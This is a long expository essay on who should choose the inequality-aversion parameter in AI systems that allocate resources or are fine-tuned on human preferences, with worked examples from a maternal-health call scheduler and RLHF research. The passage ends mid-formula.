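# Who sets the inequality-aversion parameter of a deployed AI system

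## What the inequality-aversion parameter is and when it can be set

An AI system that divides a scarce resource among many people has to balance the total benefit against how evenly that benefit is spread. The inequality-aversion parameter, ε, sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. At ε = 0, a gain counts the same whoever gets it, and higher values give more weight to people who are worse off. Economists have used the parameter since the 1970s to measure income inequality. Machine-learning researchers have since built it into systems that allocate resources, where someone has to choose its value.

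One such system helped decide which new mothers in India got a phone call from a health worker. ARMMAN, a non-profit there, sends women automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care. Roughly nine in ten of these women live below the international poverty line. Many stop listening to the messages, so health workers call some of them. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports 200,000 enrolled mothers and enough staff for about 1,000 live calls a week.

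*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called SAHELI drew up the weekly call list from April 2022. A mother counts as engaged in a week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system uses her registration details and other mothers' listening records to estimate how likely she is to start or stop listening, with and without a call. It then computes her priority score, the Whittle index, which is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make the two choices equally good. The health workers call the mothers with the highest scores. Each engaged week counts as a reward of 1 and any other week as 0, and the system aims for the largest total over all mothers, with later weeks discounted.

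That total counts ten extra weeks of listening the same whether they come from ten mothers who already listen most of the time or from one who had nearly stopped. Adding up the rewards this way sets ε = 0, even if nobody writes that value down.

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain the danger: a person who would benefit from help, but slightly less efficiently than others, may never get any. They imagine a diabetes programme with too few blood-sugar monitors. One group of patients is good with technology and improves quickly. A second also improves but needs the monitors for about twice as long, and a third improves with or without them. Maximising total improvement sends the monitors to the first group and leaves the second with nothing. Equal shares would be a poor remedy, because some monitors would go to people who do not need them.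 (This is a hazard of the objective. It is not a finding about SAHELI's own lists.)

### The power mean

A welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's outcomes into one score for comparing options. The family of welfare functions that ε indexes is the power mean. For n people with positive outcomes u₁ to uₙ, the score is

$$W_\varepsilon(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

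Computer scientists usually write the exponent as p, so that p = 1 − ε. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) covers p from minus infinity to 1, which is the same as ε from infinity down to 0. At ε = 0 the score is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian rule. At ε = 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean (multiply the n outcomes and take the nth root), which is the Nash rule. As ε goes to infinity, the score approaches the outcome of the worst-off person, which is the maximin rule, sometimes called egalitarian or Rawlsian. *Optimal Voting* (2026) also covers negative ε, mostly for completeness, out to a rule that counts only the best-off person's outcome.

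A small gain to one person raises the score in proportion to that person's outcome to the power −ε. If one person has 2 and another has 9, a small gain to the first counts (9/2)^ε times as much as the same gain to the second. This ratio is 1 at ε = 0, 4.5 at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 2.

Now suppose that two policies each serve three people. Policy A gives them (9, 9, 2) and policy B gives them (6, 6, 5).

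| ε | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 6.67 | 5.67 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.11 | 5.66 | A |
| 1 (Nash) | 5.45 | 5.65 | B |
| 2 | 4.15 | 5.63 | B |
| ∞ (maximin) | 2 | 5 | B |

The choice flips from A to B near ε = 0.85. Moving from A to B takes three points from each of the two better-served people and gives three to the third, so the two together lose two points for every point the third person gains. Starting from A, a very small transfer at that rate is worthwhile once ε passes 0.46, because a point gained by the third person then counts more than twice as much as a point lost by either of the others. As more points move, the gap between them narrows and the third person's gains carry less extra weight, so the whole move isn't worthwhile until ε reaches about 0.85.

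How much a disagreement about ε matters therefore depends on the options. People who hold ε = 1 and ε = 50 both pick B, but people who hold 0.8 and 0.9 choose differently. Kim and colleagues warn that in trained systems, too, a small change in the parameter can sometimes produce a very different policy.

In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson put the parameter to a related use, which is probably the easiest way to understand the numbers. His measure is 1 minus the ratio of the power mean to the ordinary average. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* interprets it as the amount a society would give up to be rid of inequality. For policy A at ε = 1 it is 0.18, so someone who sets ε at 1 would accept a total 18 per cent smaller if everyone got an equal share. The figure is zero at ε = 0 and 70 per cent under maximin.

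There is a mathematical reason for using this family. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, proved that a welfare function must be a power mean if it meets seven conditions. The score must rise whenever anyone gains, ignore who is who, and change continuously. The ranking of options must not depend on people whom the choice does not affect, and must stay the same when all outcomes grow by a common factor. The score must also grow by that factor, and must equal 1 when everyone has 1. Adding the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, under which evening out a fixed total never makes things worse, also rules out negative values of ε.

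The theorem allows any value of the parameter from zero upwards. It also rests on conditions that a reasonable person could reject. One condition is that multiplying everyone's outcomes by a common factor must not change the ranking. This rules out special priority for people below a fixed floor, such as a minimum standard of care, because the multiplication could lift them over the floor and so change the ranking. Someone who believes in such a floor has a reason to want a different family.

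The parameter ε is different from a set of weights on particular people or groups, though the two are easy to confuse. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) treats them as separate quantities, and an example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) shows the practical difference. A delivery company trains an agent to complete as many deliveries as possible, and service to some places gets worse. The engineers raise the reward for those places, and the agent starts neglecting others. With fixed weights, the favoured group is chosen in advance, whereas a positive ε gives extra weight to whoever is behind at the time. Fan and colleagues note that without this extra weight, a plain sum ranks giving two users (10, 0) above giving them (4, 4).

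Very high values approach maximin, which spends the whole budget on the worst-off group even if that group barely responds to help, however much everyone else loses. Killian and colleagues make this objection and suggest the Nash rule as a compromise. In their small example, two groups share two units of budget. The utilitarian rule produces outcomes of (1, 12), the Nash rule (3, 8) and maximin (5, 4), for totals of 13, 11 and 9.

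### What the outcomes measure

A value of ε means nothing until someone says what the outcomes are. The distinction that matters most is between income and wellbeing.

If the outcomes are sums of money, a positive ε need not express any concern for equality. A hundred rupees do more for a poor family than for a rich one, so even someone who only wants to maximise total wellbeing will give more weight to the poor family's gain. If the outcomes are levels of wellbeing, they already reflect this difference, and a positive ε expresses a further judgement that an equal improvement matters more in a life that is going worse. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, include the falling value of extra consumption, which utilitarians also accept, in the measure of wellbeing. They treat the degree of aversion to inequality in wellbeing as a separate ethical choice, which only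 prioritarians (people who give priority to the worse off) have to make.

Suppose a person's wellbeing is the square root of their income. A utilitarian who adds up wellbeing is then adding up square roots of income, which ranks options exactly as ε = 0.5 on income does. Someone who holds ε = 0.5 about wellbeing adds up fourth roots of income, which corresponds to ε = 0.75 on income. So ε = 0.5 can describe a person with no aversion to unequal wellbeing, if it applies to income, or a person with a fair amount, if it applies to wellbeing. In this example, the diminishing effect of income on wellbeing and the aversion to unequal wellbeing are interchangeable sources of curvature. *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income* (Kaplow, 2010) shows that in general they are not, so no simple table can convert one ε into the other.

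The error can change which policy the system selects. Estimates of how fast the value of money falls as income rises tend to lie between about 1.2 and 1.5. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) put the British public's median ε for life satisfaction at 0.48. If the points in the running example are points of life satisfaction, an ε of 0.48 leads to policy A. An engineer who took 1.3 from a study of income would install policy B, and could cite respectable research for that value.

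SAHELI's unit is a week of listening, not income or wellbeing. An ε for that unit would have to combine a judgement about fairness with a factual guess about whether a mother's twentieth week of messages helps her as much as her second. Neither kind of published estimate combines the two.

The ranking also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Adding ten points to every outcome in the running example turns A into (19, 19, 12) and B into (16, 16, 15). The gaps between people stay the same, but the Nash rule now ranks A above B. The power mean makes sense only on a scale where zero means none, and Adler and Treich count the choice of such a scale among the ethical decisions that this approach requires. Once ε reaches 1, a single person at exactly zero also makes the whole score zero, however well the others do, which is a problem in a programme where some mothers listen to nothing.

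Someone also has to decide which units to compare. Killian and colleagues compare groups of patients rather than individuals, and found that the Nash rule then favours small groups unless the designer corrects for size. A similar choice arises when outcomes depend on chance. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets everything, they do equally well on average, but every toss leaves one of them with nothing. Fan and colleagues apply the welfare function to each actual result because applying it to the averages would make the coin toss look perfectly fair.

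### Where the number enters

The parameter can be set as early as reward design, when someone defines success for the system. SAHELI's was implicitly set to zero at this stage. Killian and colleagues also work at this stage, replacing the sum over everyone with a maximin or Nash objective across groups before any policy exists.

Developers can set ε for a language model during fine-tuning, when they adjust the trained model using people's judgements of its answers. These people disagree, and a developer who learns a separate reward function for each group of them needs a rule for combining these functions. That rule implies a value of ε, whether or not the developer states it. Kim and colleagues list proposals that use the Nash rule, the maximin rule and "α-fairness", where α is the same parameter as ε. They add that such work typically assumes one fixed welfare function and trains one model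 for it, which means that everyone who later uses the model gets the same ε.

A developer can instead leave ε to be set at deployment. It can train a conditioned model, a single model that takes ε as an input and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Or it can train a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every value of ε. Kim and colleagues built a portfolio from the ARMMAN programme's data. The organisation that runs the system then picks a value or a policy, and can change that choice later without retraining.

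The latest point at which the parameter can be set is the individual request. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) describes a tool in which a person states a priority in ordinary words and a language model rewrites the reward function to match. When a request names two groups, either a person or the system has to balance them. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that a language model given this task chose unpredictably, sometimes heavily favouring one group and sometimes picking an option that was worse for both groups than another. In their system, the language model only writes candidate reward functions, 20 of them in the experiments. A separate component scores each candidate against each part of the request, and the user chooses whether to select one by the utilitarian, Nash or maximin rule.

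In a sense this gives the health worker control of ε, but the outcomes in that calculation are the parts of her request. If she asks for priority for older mothers and for low-income mothers, maximin protects whichever of those two requests is being met less well. A mother who is neither older nor low-income does not count in the score unless the worker adds a clause for her. The same three rules would do something quite different if the system applied them to each mother individually.

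### Four parties and three questions

Four parties have a stake in the inequality-aversion parameter. The developer trains the system, the deployer puts it to use, the user operates it, and the affected person bears the results. In the SAHELI project, the developers were researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind, who worked closely with the deployer, ARMMAN. The users were the health workers, who received the list in a mobile app and made the calls. The affected people were the mothers, whose ages, incomes and listening records went into the calculation. The published design has no step at which the mothers chose what the calculation was for. The user and the affected person are often the same with a chatbot but rarely in an allocation system, where a government or a citizens' assembly might also reasonably claim a say.

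Any arrangement for choosing ε can be judged by three questions. The first is whether it works, meaning that the people choosing can tell what a value will do and the system then does it. The second is who answers for the choice. If a mother who never got a call asks why, somebody should be able to explain the choice and have the power to change it. The third is who had the right to choose. An arrangement can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a health worker who sets the rule with each request may know the families better than any researcher does, but still have no authority to weigh the mothers on her own list against those on a colleague's.

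## The case for the developer fixing one value in training

In the simplest arrangement, the developer picks one value of ε, trains the system with it and releases a system that nobody else can adjust. SAHELI is close to this, except that nobody wrote down that its ε is zero.

Fixing one value appeals largely because a developer can test it before release. A small change in ε can produce a very different policy, so testing a system at 0.8 may reveal little about how it behaves at 0.9. With one fixed value, the developer has only one system to check, and can examine who gains and who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows what this could look like. The researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers, then computed how each person would fare under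 several ways of training a model. When the model maximised total welfare, some people did worse than if it had picked answers at random. The researchers could prevent this by requiring that nobody fall below a chosen floor, but average welfare fell as they raised the floor. The calculation assumes that the developer knows roughly what people will ask, and that a fixed list of features captures what they want.

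OpenAI already tests how well its models follow the Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). A developer that published its ε could test its models against that value in much the same way.

A fixed value also treats like cases alike. If each of ARMMAN's health workers set her own ε, two mothers with identical records could have different chances of a call because they were on different workers' lists.

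Deployers also often benefit from a particular value of ε. A company that earns money from total use would do best at ε = 0, and a clinic that reports its average result can raise that average by neglecting the patients who are hardest to treat. Neither can change ε if the developer has fixed it in training. Someone who asks why the system passed them over also has one party to question, because the developer chose the value, knows the reason and can change it in the next version, whatever the law says about liability. The drawback is less flexibility, since, as *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues, training on a single weighting narrows what later choices can recover.

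### Arguments for particular values

A developer who accepts this role still needs a number. The best-known argument for ε = 0 rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns prospects, which are options whose results depend on chance. The theorem assumes that each person ranks prospects by expected utility, meaning the average of some utility over the possible results, and that society's ranking obeys the same axioms. It also assumes Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

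$$U(x)=a+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,u_i(x)$$

where a is a constant. Equal weights need the further assumption that the ranking ignores who is who, with everyone's utility on a common scale. The rule is then the plain average.

An example shows why a positive ε conflicts with these premises. Two people can each have 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 9 and the other 1. Both are indifferent because each expects 5 either way. Applying the Nash rule to the actual results gives 5 for the certain option and 3 for either result of the toss, which breaks Pareto indifference. Applying it to each person's average instead gives both options 5. But the toss then scores 5 while each of its possible results scores 3, and a social ranking that follows expected utility can't place a gamble above all of its possible results.

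Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it to justify making the population's average utility the target of training. The argument is serious, but it doesn't settle the value of ε for wellbeing. Someone who cares about inequality can deny that society should be indifferent to a toss that is certain to leave one person badly off. The utilities in the theorem also describe how people choose under risk, which may differ from how well their lives go. If people are cautious with their own wellbeing, so that their utility is the square root of their wellbeing, adding up utilities is equivalent to applying ε = 0.5 to wellbeing.

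At the other extreme, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) to apply the maximin rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fine-tuning a language model on people's judgements. Their method groups annotators by preference and trains for the group that the model serves worst. Wojtowicz and colleagues have since shown how to get a maximin result for individuals. They find the highest minimum that a model can guarantee to everyone, then choose the policy with the largest total among those that meet that minimum.

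Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, chose ε = 1 for a chatbot. Their training reward includes the geometric mean √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. They give two reasons: the score is zero if either side gets nothing, so training cannot ignore a side, and a gain counts for less when it goes to the side that is already ahead. These reasons also support other values, because every ε from 1 upwards gives a zero score when one side has nothing, and every positive ε favours the side that is behind.

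The two sides, U and L, are combined scores rather than people. U combines answer quality with rewards for short answers and quick reasoning. L combines answer quality and brevity with a score for the model's reasoning, which makes up 40 per cent of L. Half of that reasoning score is for following a set format, and half is for how well the model analyses what each side stands to gain. This ε therefore trades a user's satisfaction against running costs and the way the model reasons, so it is a poor precedent for trading one patient's health against another's.

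GTAlign also exposes a gap in the argument about interested deployers. The model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user before it answers. Long answers cost the provider money under a flat subscription, and the user money when the price depends on length. Zhu and colleagues let the provider interrupt the model, edit the payoffs to match the pricing, and let it continue. In their example, the edit changed the reply from a clarifying question to a direct answer without retraining the model or changing ε. A developer who wants to bind deployers therefore has to fix the measure of outcomes as well as the parameter.

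### From a formula to a number

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to derive the whole objective from stated principles. They want an AI agent to increase people's power, measured by how many different goals a person could reach, whatever that person wants. Let X be the effective number of these goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, and goals the person might fail to reach count for less.

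Their score for a population must meet four of the conditions in Cousins's theorem, such as ignoring who is who. Together these imply that the score depends on a sum of one function of each person's power. The Pigou–Dalton principle, applied to the logarithm of X, then requires that function to be concave. Many concave functions would do, and Heitzig and Potham pick one of the standard ones, which gives

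$$-\sum_{h}X_h^{-\xi},\qquad \xi>0$$

This ranks options at any one moment as a power mean of X with ε = 1 + ξ would.

The value ξ = 1, and therefore ε = 2, is meant to protect a person's last real choice. Suppose two people have two options each, for a score of −½ − ½ = −1. If the agent takes an option from the first person, leaving one, that person alone contributes −1, and the total stays below −1 however many options the second person gains. At any smaller ξ, a large enough gain to the second person would make up for the loss.

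The protection holds only against a gain to one other person. Three people with two options each have a total score of −1.5. If the agent cuts one of them to a single option and raises the other two to five each, the total improves to −1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −1.4. To protect the last choice against any gain to N others who start with two options each, 2^ξ must be at least N + 1. This requires an ε of about 11 for a thousand other people and about 21 for a million.

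Their experiment does not help to choose among these values. A simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way in all five training runs, but it was helping only one human, so it never had to trade one person's power against another's.

This is a general problem for a developer who relies on axioms. Cousins's theorem also leaves the value open. Even with a defensible formula, the developer needs some other way to choose the number. The developer's best reply is probably that the number can come from a concrete promise, as Heitzig and Potham's did, and that people can argue about a promise more easily than about an exponent. But the promise is itself a moral choice, and the example shows that ε can move from 2 to 21 depending on whether the promise refers to one other person or a million.

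### The rule that ordinary training applies

Most developers of language models don't state an ε, but their training still combines the judgements of people who disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general claim that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

In RLHF, annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which scores answers so that a wider gap between two scores predicts a more lopsided vote, and then tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree, the scores rank answers by the Borda rule, given unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer freely. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a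 randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the developer first reduces each comparison to a majority verdict, as many do, the scores instead follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

Neither rule is a power mean, because both use only how often one answer beats another, not how well off each person is under each option. Aouad and colleagues describe a case where this matters, in which 70 per cent of people slightly prefer a new answer to the existing one and 30 per cent strongly object to it. Suppose the first group gains 1 point and the second loses 10. In the standard model of how people choose, people with a slight preference often pick the other answer, but the new one still wins about 51 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore ranks the new answer higher, and would do so however large the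 minority's loss was.

If everyone starts at 20, the new answer lowers the average by 2.3 points, to 17.7. A power mean with ε of zero or more never exceeds the average, so the new answer scores below 20 for every such ε. In this case, standard training leads to an answer that no degree of concern for the worse off, including none, could justify.

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, an RLHF model affects each person, on average, as if it answered every question by picking an annotator at random and following the annotator's choice. This holds if the questions in training match those in use and the paper's assumptions about preferences are correct. In the example, the model would give the disliked answer about half the time. A developer who tunes the model harder towards high scores pushes that share towards 100 per cent.

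Drawing an annotator at random is a reasonable rule. When annotators choose consistently, none can gain by misreporting, and a unanimous group gets what it wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss compared with maximising the total can be arbitrarily large, but they found only limited losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers. However, the rule's weights depend on who does the labelling, and it has no ε for anyone to inspect.

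A developer who wants a particular ε may also need different data. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average utilities are equal and the Nash rule ranks the first answer higher, but annotators split evenly between the two, as they would if everyone were indifferent. One comparison per annotator cannot distinguish disagreement from indifference, but two can be enough under fairly mild conditions on how preferences vary.

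### Whether the choice is visible

All this supports the objection that a developer's choice is usually invisible, sometimes even to the developer. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) argue in *Differential Voting* that the habit of using one standard loss function (the quantity that training minimises) hides the moral assumptions inside it. They offer several loss functions that correspond to different voting rules, so that a developer has to pick one.

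A product design decision can also set ε implicitly. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies how many questions an assistant should ask before it guesses the rest of what a user wants. The study used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and applied a penalty of 0.3 of a correct guess for each question. The best number of questions was four at ε = 0, nine at ε = 5 and all ten at ε = 10. Stopping at four gives the highest average but favours people with majority tastes. An engineer who chooses four because it makes users happiest on average has in effect chosen a low ε, but would probably describe the decision as one about convenience.

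Defenders of a fixed value can answer that this objection is a reason to publish the value, which would give critics a specific number to dispute. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that explicit settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but point out that RLHF already distributes harm across people and sets their weights through the choice of annotators.

The large laboratories publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets priorities and limits for conflicts between users and operators, the businesses that deploy the model. The model should lean towards following the operator's instructions unless that would mean actively harming users, keeping them from help they urgently need or causing significant harm to third parties, among other exceptions. Operators can adjust default behaviour within Anthropic's bounds but should not direct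 the model against users' basic interests. These limits put the argument about interested deployers into practice. The rules contain no rate at which one person's gain makes up for another's loss, and the exception for third parties works more like the fixed floor that a power mean cannot express.

Anthropic describes its constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but it wrote the document for general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built to allocate health workers' calls might be one of them.

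OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) comes closer to a view about distribution when it rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". But people who favor ε = 0.1 and people who favor ε = 10 could both agree with that statement, and a tester could not use it to tell their systems apart.

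## The case for letting deployers and users adjust the value

A developer can instead leave ε as a setting for the deployer, or sometimes the user, to choose after training. Supporters argue that programmes and values differ in ways a developer cannot foresee.

Programmes measure different outcomes. SAHELI counts weeks of listening, while a diabetes programme might count months of stable blood sugar, so the same ε expresses a different judgement in each. A developer that sold one allocation model to both would be choosing ε without knowing the unit of the outcome. The deployer knows the unit, has some idea of what zero means on that scale, and knows who is on the list.

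Two deployers with identical data may also disagree about how much priority the worst-off should get, without either being mistaken. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) make this argument about chatbots in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*. Training on one averaged preference hides the disagreement and weights the qualities of an answer differently than many people would.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) points out that combining several goals into one reward before training assumes somebody already knows the right balance, which is rarely true. Requirements also change after release. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases where a regulator demands compliance before the developer has time to retrain, and where one model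 serves many clients with different ideas of fairness.

An adjustable value can keep some of the advantages of a fixed one. If ARMMAN sets one ε for its whole programme, the system still treats like cases alike. The developer can also publish a default and a permitted range, so that a clinic hoping to raise its average cannot set ε to zero. But the developer then has to show that the model behaves as it should at every value in the range, rather than at just one, and whether current methods can do that is an empirical question.

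### How to train a conditioned model

Training a separate model for every value is expensive. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, report that eleven separately trained language models took about 102 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), whereas one conditioned model covering the same eleven settings took about 9. To train such a model for ε, a developer would repeat these steps:

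1. Draw a value of the setting at random, say ε = 1.
2. Give it to the network together with the current state (this week's listening records, for example) or the prompt.
3. Let the network act, and record what each person gets.
4. Score those outcomes under the drawn setting, which here means the Nash rule.
5. Adjust the network so that, at this setting, it takes high-scoring actions more often.

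After enough rounds, the network has learned how its behaviour should vary with the setting, and the deployer can enter any value in the range, including values not used in training.

The developer can use each record from step 3 many times, because a result such as 9, 9 and 2 for three people can be scored at every ε. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use this property in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their network predicts each person's future total separately for each available action and applies the welfare function only when it compares actions, so they can pair stored experience with newly drawn settings.

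The simplest way to give a language model the setting is to write it into the prompt. MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' method, starts each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a description of each quality. The model answers, separate reward models score the answer on each quality, and the weighted sum of these scores is the reward. In one example, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists some animals. With equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

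The developer still has to decide how often to draw each setting during training, and a model tends to perform badly at settings that were rarely drawn. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same choice collapsed the range of results, and drawing more extreme weights worked better. MAESTRO therefore shifts the draw during training towards the weights at which the model currently scores lowest. The problem would probably be worse for ε, which has no upper limit. If a developer drew mostly values below 1, a deployer could still set ε to 10 but would get a poorly trained policy.

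Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the setting into the network's parameters instead. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small trainable component, called an adapter, for each quality. For weights w₁ to w_T on T qualities, the parameters of a layer are

$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+c\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\Delta_t$$

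where θ₀ is the original layer, Δ_t is the adapter for quality t, and c is a constant. The same weights combine the reward scores in training, so the adapters learn together under many different mixtures. Training starts from equal weights and gradually brings in more lopsided ones.

Across eleven settings on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's average helpfulness score varied by 1.93 points and its harmlessness score by 1.98. For a model that read its weights from the prompt, the scores varied by only 0.30 and 0.38. The comparison did not include MAESTRO. Raising the weight on a quality occasionally lowered its score, once with LambdaMix and five times with the prompt-reading model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, LambdaMix's harmlessness score varied by only 0.32. Changing a setting can evidently have little effect, so a deployer would want to see the measured range before relying on it.

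### Weights on qualities and ε across people

MAESTRO, LambdaMix and six of the seven earlier methods in Lee and colleagues' comparison adjust weights on the qualities of an answer. The seventh takes target scores instead. None of these settings is an inequality-aversion parameter (ε). A user who asks for shorter answers mostly affects herself, whereas a change in ε takes something from one person and gives it to another.

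Making the people themselves the objectives, with a weight on each, would not turn such a dial into an ε dial either. Suppose there are two people and three options, which give them (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5). With a weight of w on the first person and 1 − w on the second, the options score

$$1+9w,\qquad 10-9w,\qquad 5$$

The first two scores always add up to 11, so one of them is at least 5.5 and the equal option is never chosen. Changing this setting switches the deployer directly from favouring one person to favouring the other. The maximin rule picks (5, 5) because the worse-off person gets 5 instead of 1. Every power mean with ε above about 0.22 also picks (5, 5).

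Weights can do the job if they belong to ranks instead of named people. This is the idea of generalised Gini welfare, which Siddique and colleagues use in their conditioned models. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best and takes

$$G(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

where u₍₁₎ is the worst-off person's outcome. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the option (10, 1) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 and (5, 5) scores 5. Nearly equal weights approach the utilitarian rule, and putting nearly all the weight on the lowest rank approaches maximin. For the earlier policies A, with outcomes (9, 9, 2), and B, with (6, 6, 5), the choice moves to B once the worst-off person's weight passes one half.

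Generalised Gini welfare is not a power mean, and no formula converts its weights into an ε that always gives the same ranking. Its practical advantage is that its ranking, unlike the Nash rule's, does not depend on where the scale's zero is, because adding ten points to everyone's outcome adds ten points to every score.

In exchange, the rule breaks one of Cousins's conditions, that people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two lowest-ranked people count in the ratio 2 to 1. If a third person falls below them both, the original two count 3 to 1, and a transfer between them that was not worthwhile before can become worthwhile. The rule also needs one weight per person. A programme as large as ARMMAN's would need a formula to generate all the weights from one number, and somebody would have to choose that formula.

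### What changes when the policy may randomise

A coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10) gives each person 5.5 on average, which is more than either gets from the equal option. Whether the toss is better depends on when the welfare function comes in. The welfare of expected outcomes averages each person's results first and then applies the function. Expected welfare applies the function to each actual result and then averages the scores. Under maximin the two methods disagree:

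| | (5, 5) for certain | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of expected outcomes | 5 | 5.5 |
| Expected welfare | 5 | 1 |

Fan and colleagues use expected welfare. In their inference-time paper, Siddique and colleagues hold that only the welfare of expected outcomes can ensure fair treatment, because the welfare function is not linear. But non-linearity only explains why the two quantities differ, and is not a reason to prefer either.

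A better guide is probably whether chance evens out for the people concerned. If a programme tosses the coin every week for a year, both people average about 5.5 a week, and the expected outcomes describe their lives fairly well. If the toss allocates a transplant, it happens once, and one person is left with 1. A deployer who sets ε therefore also has to decide whether to apply it to expected or actual outcomes, and that choice can matter just as much.

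The distinction also affects a theorem that conditioned models might rely on. The convex coverage set contains the policies that are best under at least one linear weighting, and developers have good methods for finding it. Siddique and colleagues state that this set always contains a policy with the highest generalised Gini score, but the three options show that this is not always true. If the system cannot randomise, the set contains only (10, 1) and (1, 10), while the best option at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is (5, 5). If it can randomise, and the score uses expected outcomes, the even coin toss scores 5.5 and ties for best at equal linear weights, so it belongs to the set. A public agency that must treat the same case the same way every time could not use the theorem.

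### Results for dials that adjust fairness

Siddique and colleagues built three versions of their conditioned model. F-MDQ compares actions using generalised Gini welfare instead of the linear weighting. FN-MDQ also gives the network a running record of what each person has received, and FNS-MDQ adds randomised actions. In their example of why the record helps, two people have 10 and 0 so far, and the system can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The worse-off person's amount has a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. If the system counts only what it is about to add, the options score 2 and 5, so it would choose equal shares. If it also counts the past, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so it should give the 10 to the person who has nothing.

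They tested all three on simulated problems with two endangered species, three kinds of resource on a grid, and adverts for seven products. Their methods achieved higher Gini welfare than three earlier methods on every problem, and FNS-MDQ covered at least as wide a range of trade-offs as the best of the earlier methods.

Only one of the tests changed the setting after training. It applied weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), which the network had not seen, to the two-species problem. Siddique and colleagues count it as a success that the populations stayed more balanced than under a linear method. But a deployer who wants to choose the degree of aversion needs the balance to change with the weights. Equal weights are the utilitarian rule, so the system should normally tolerate more inequality at (0.5, 0.5) than at (0.9, 0.1). The formula also requires the larger weight to go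 to the worse-off species, so (0.1, 0.9) either repeats (0.9, 0.1) or favours the species that is already doing better.

Michailidis and colleagues, who first released their method in 2024, discard unfair policies instead of scoring them. They use Lorenz dominance, which sorts each set of outcomes from worst to best and compares the running totals. (8, 0) has running totals of 0 and 8, and (5, 3) has 3 and 8. The totals for (5, 3) are never lower and once higher, so it dominates. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 relaxes the test by comparing

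$$\lambda\,\sigma(v)+(1-\lambda)\,L(v)$$

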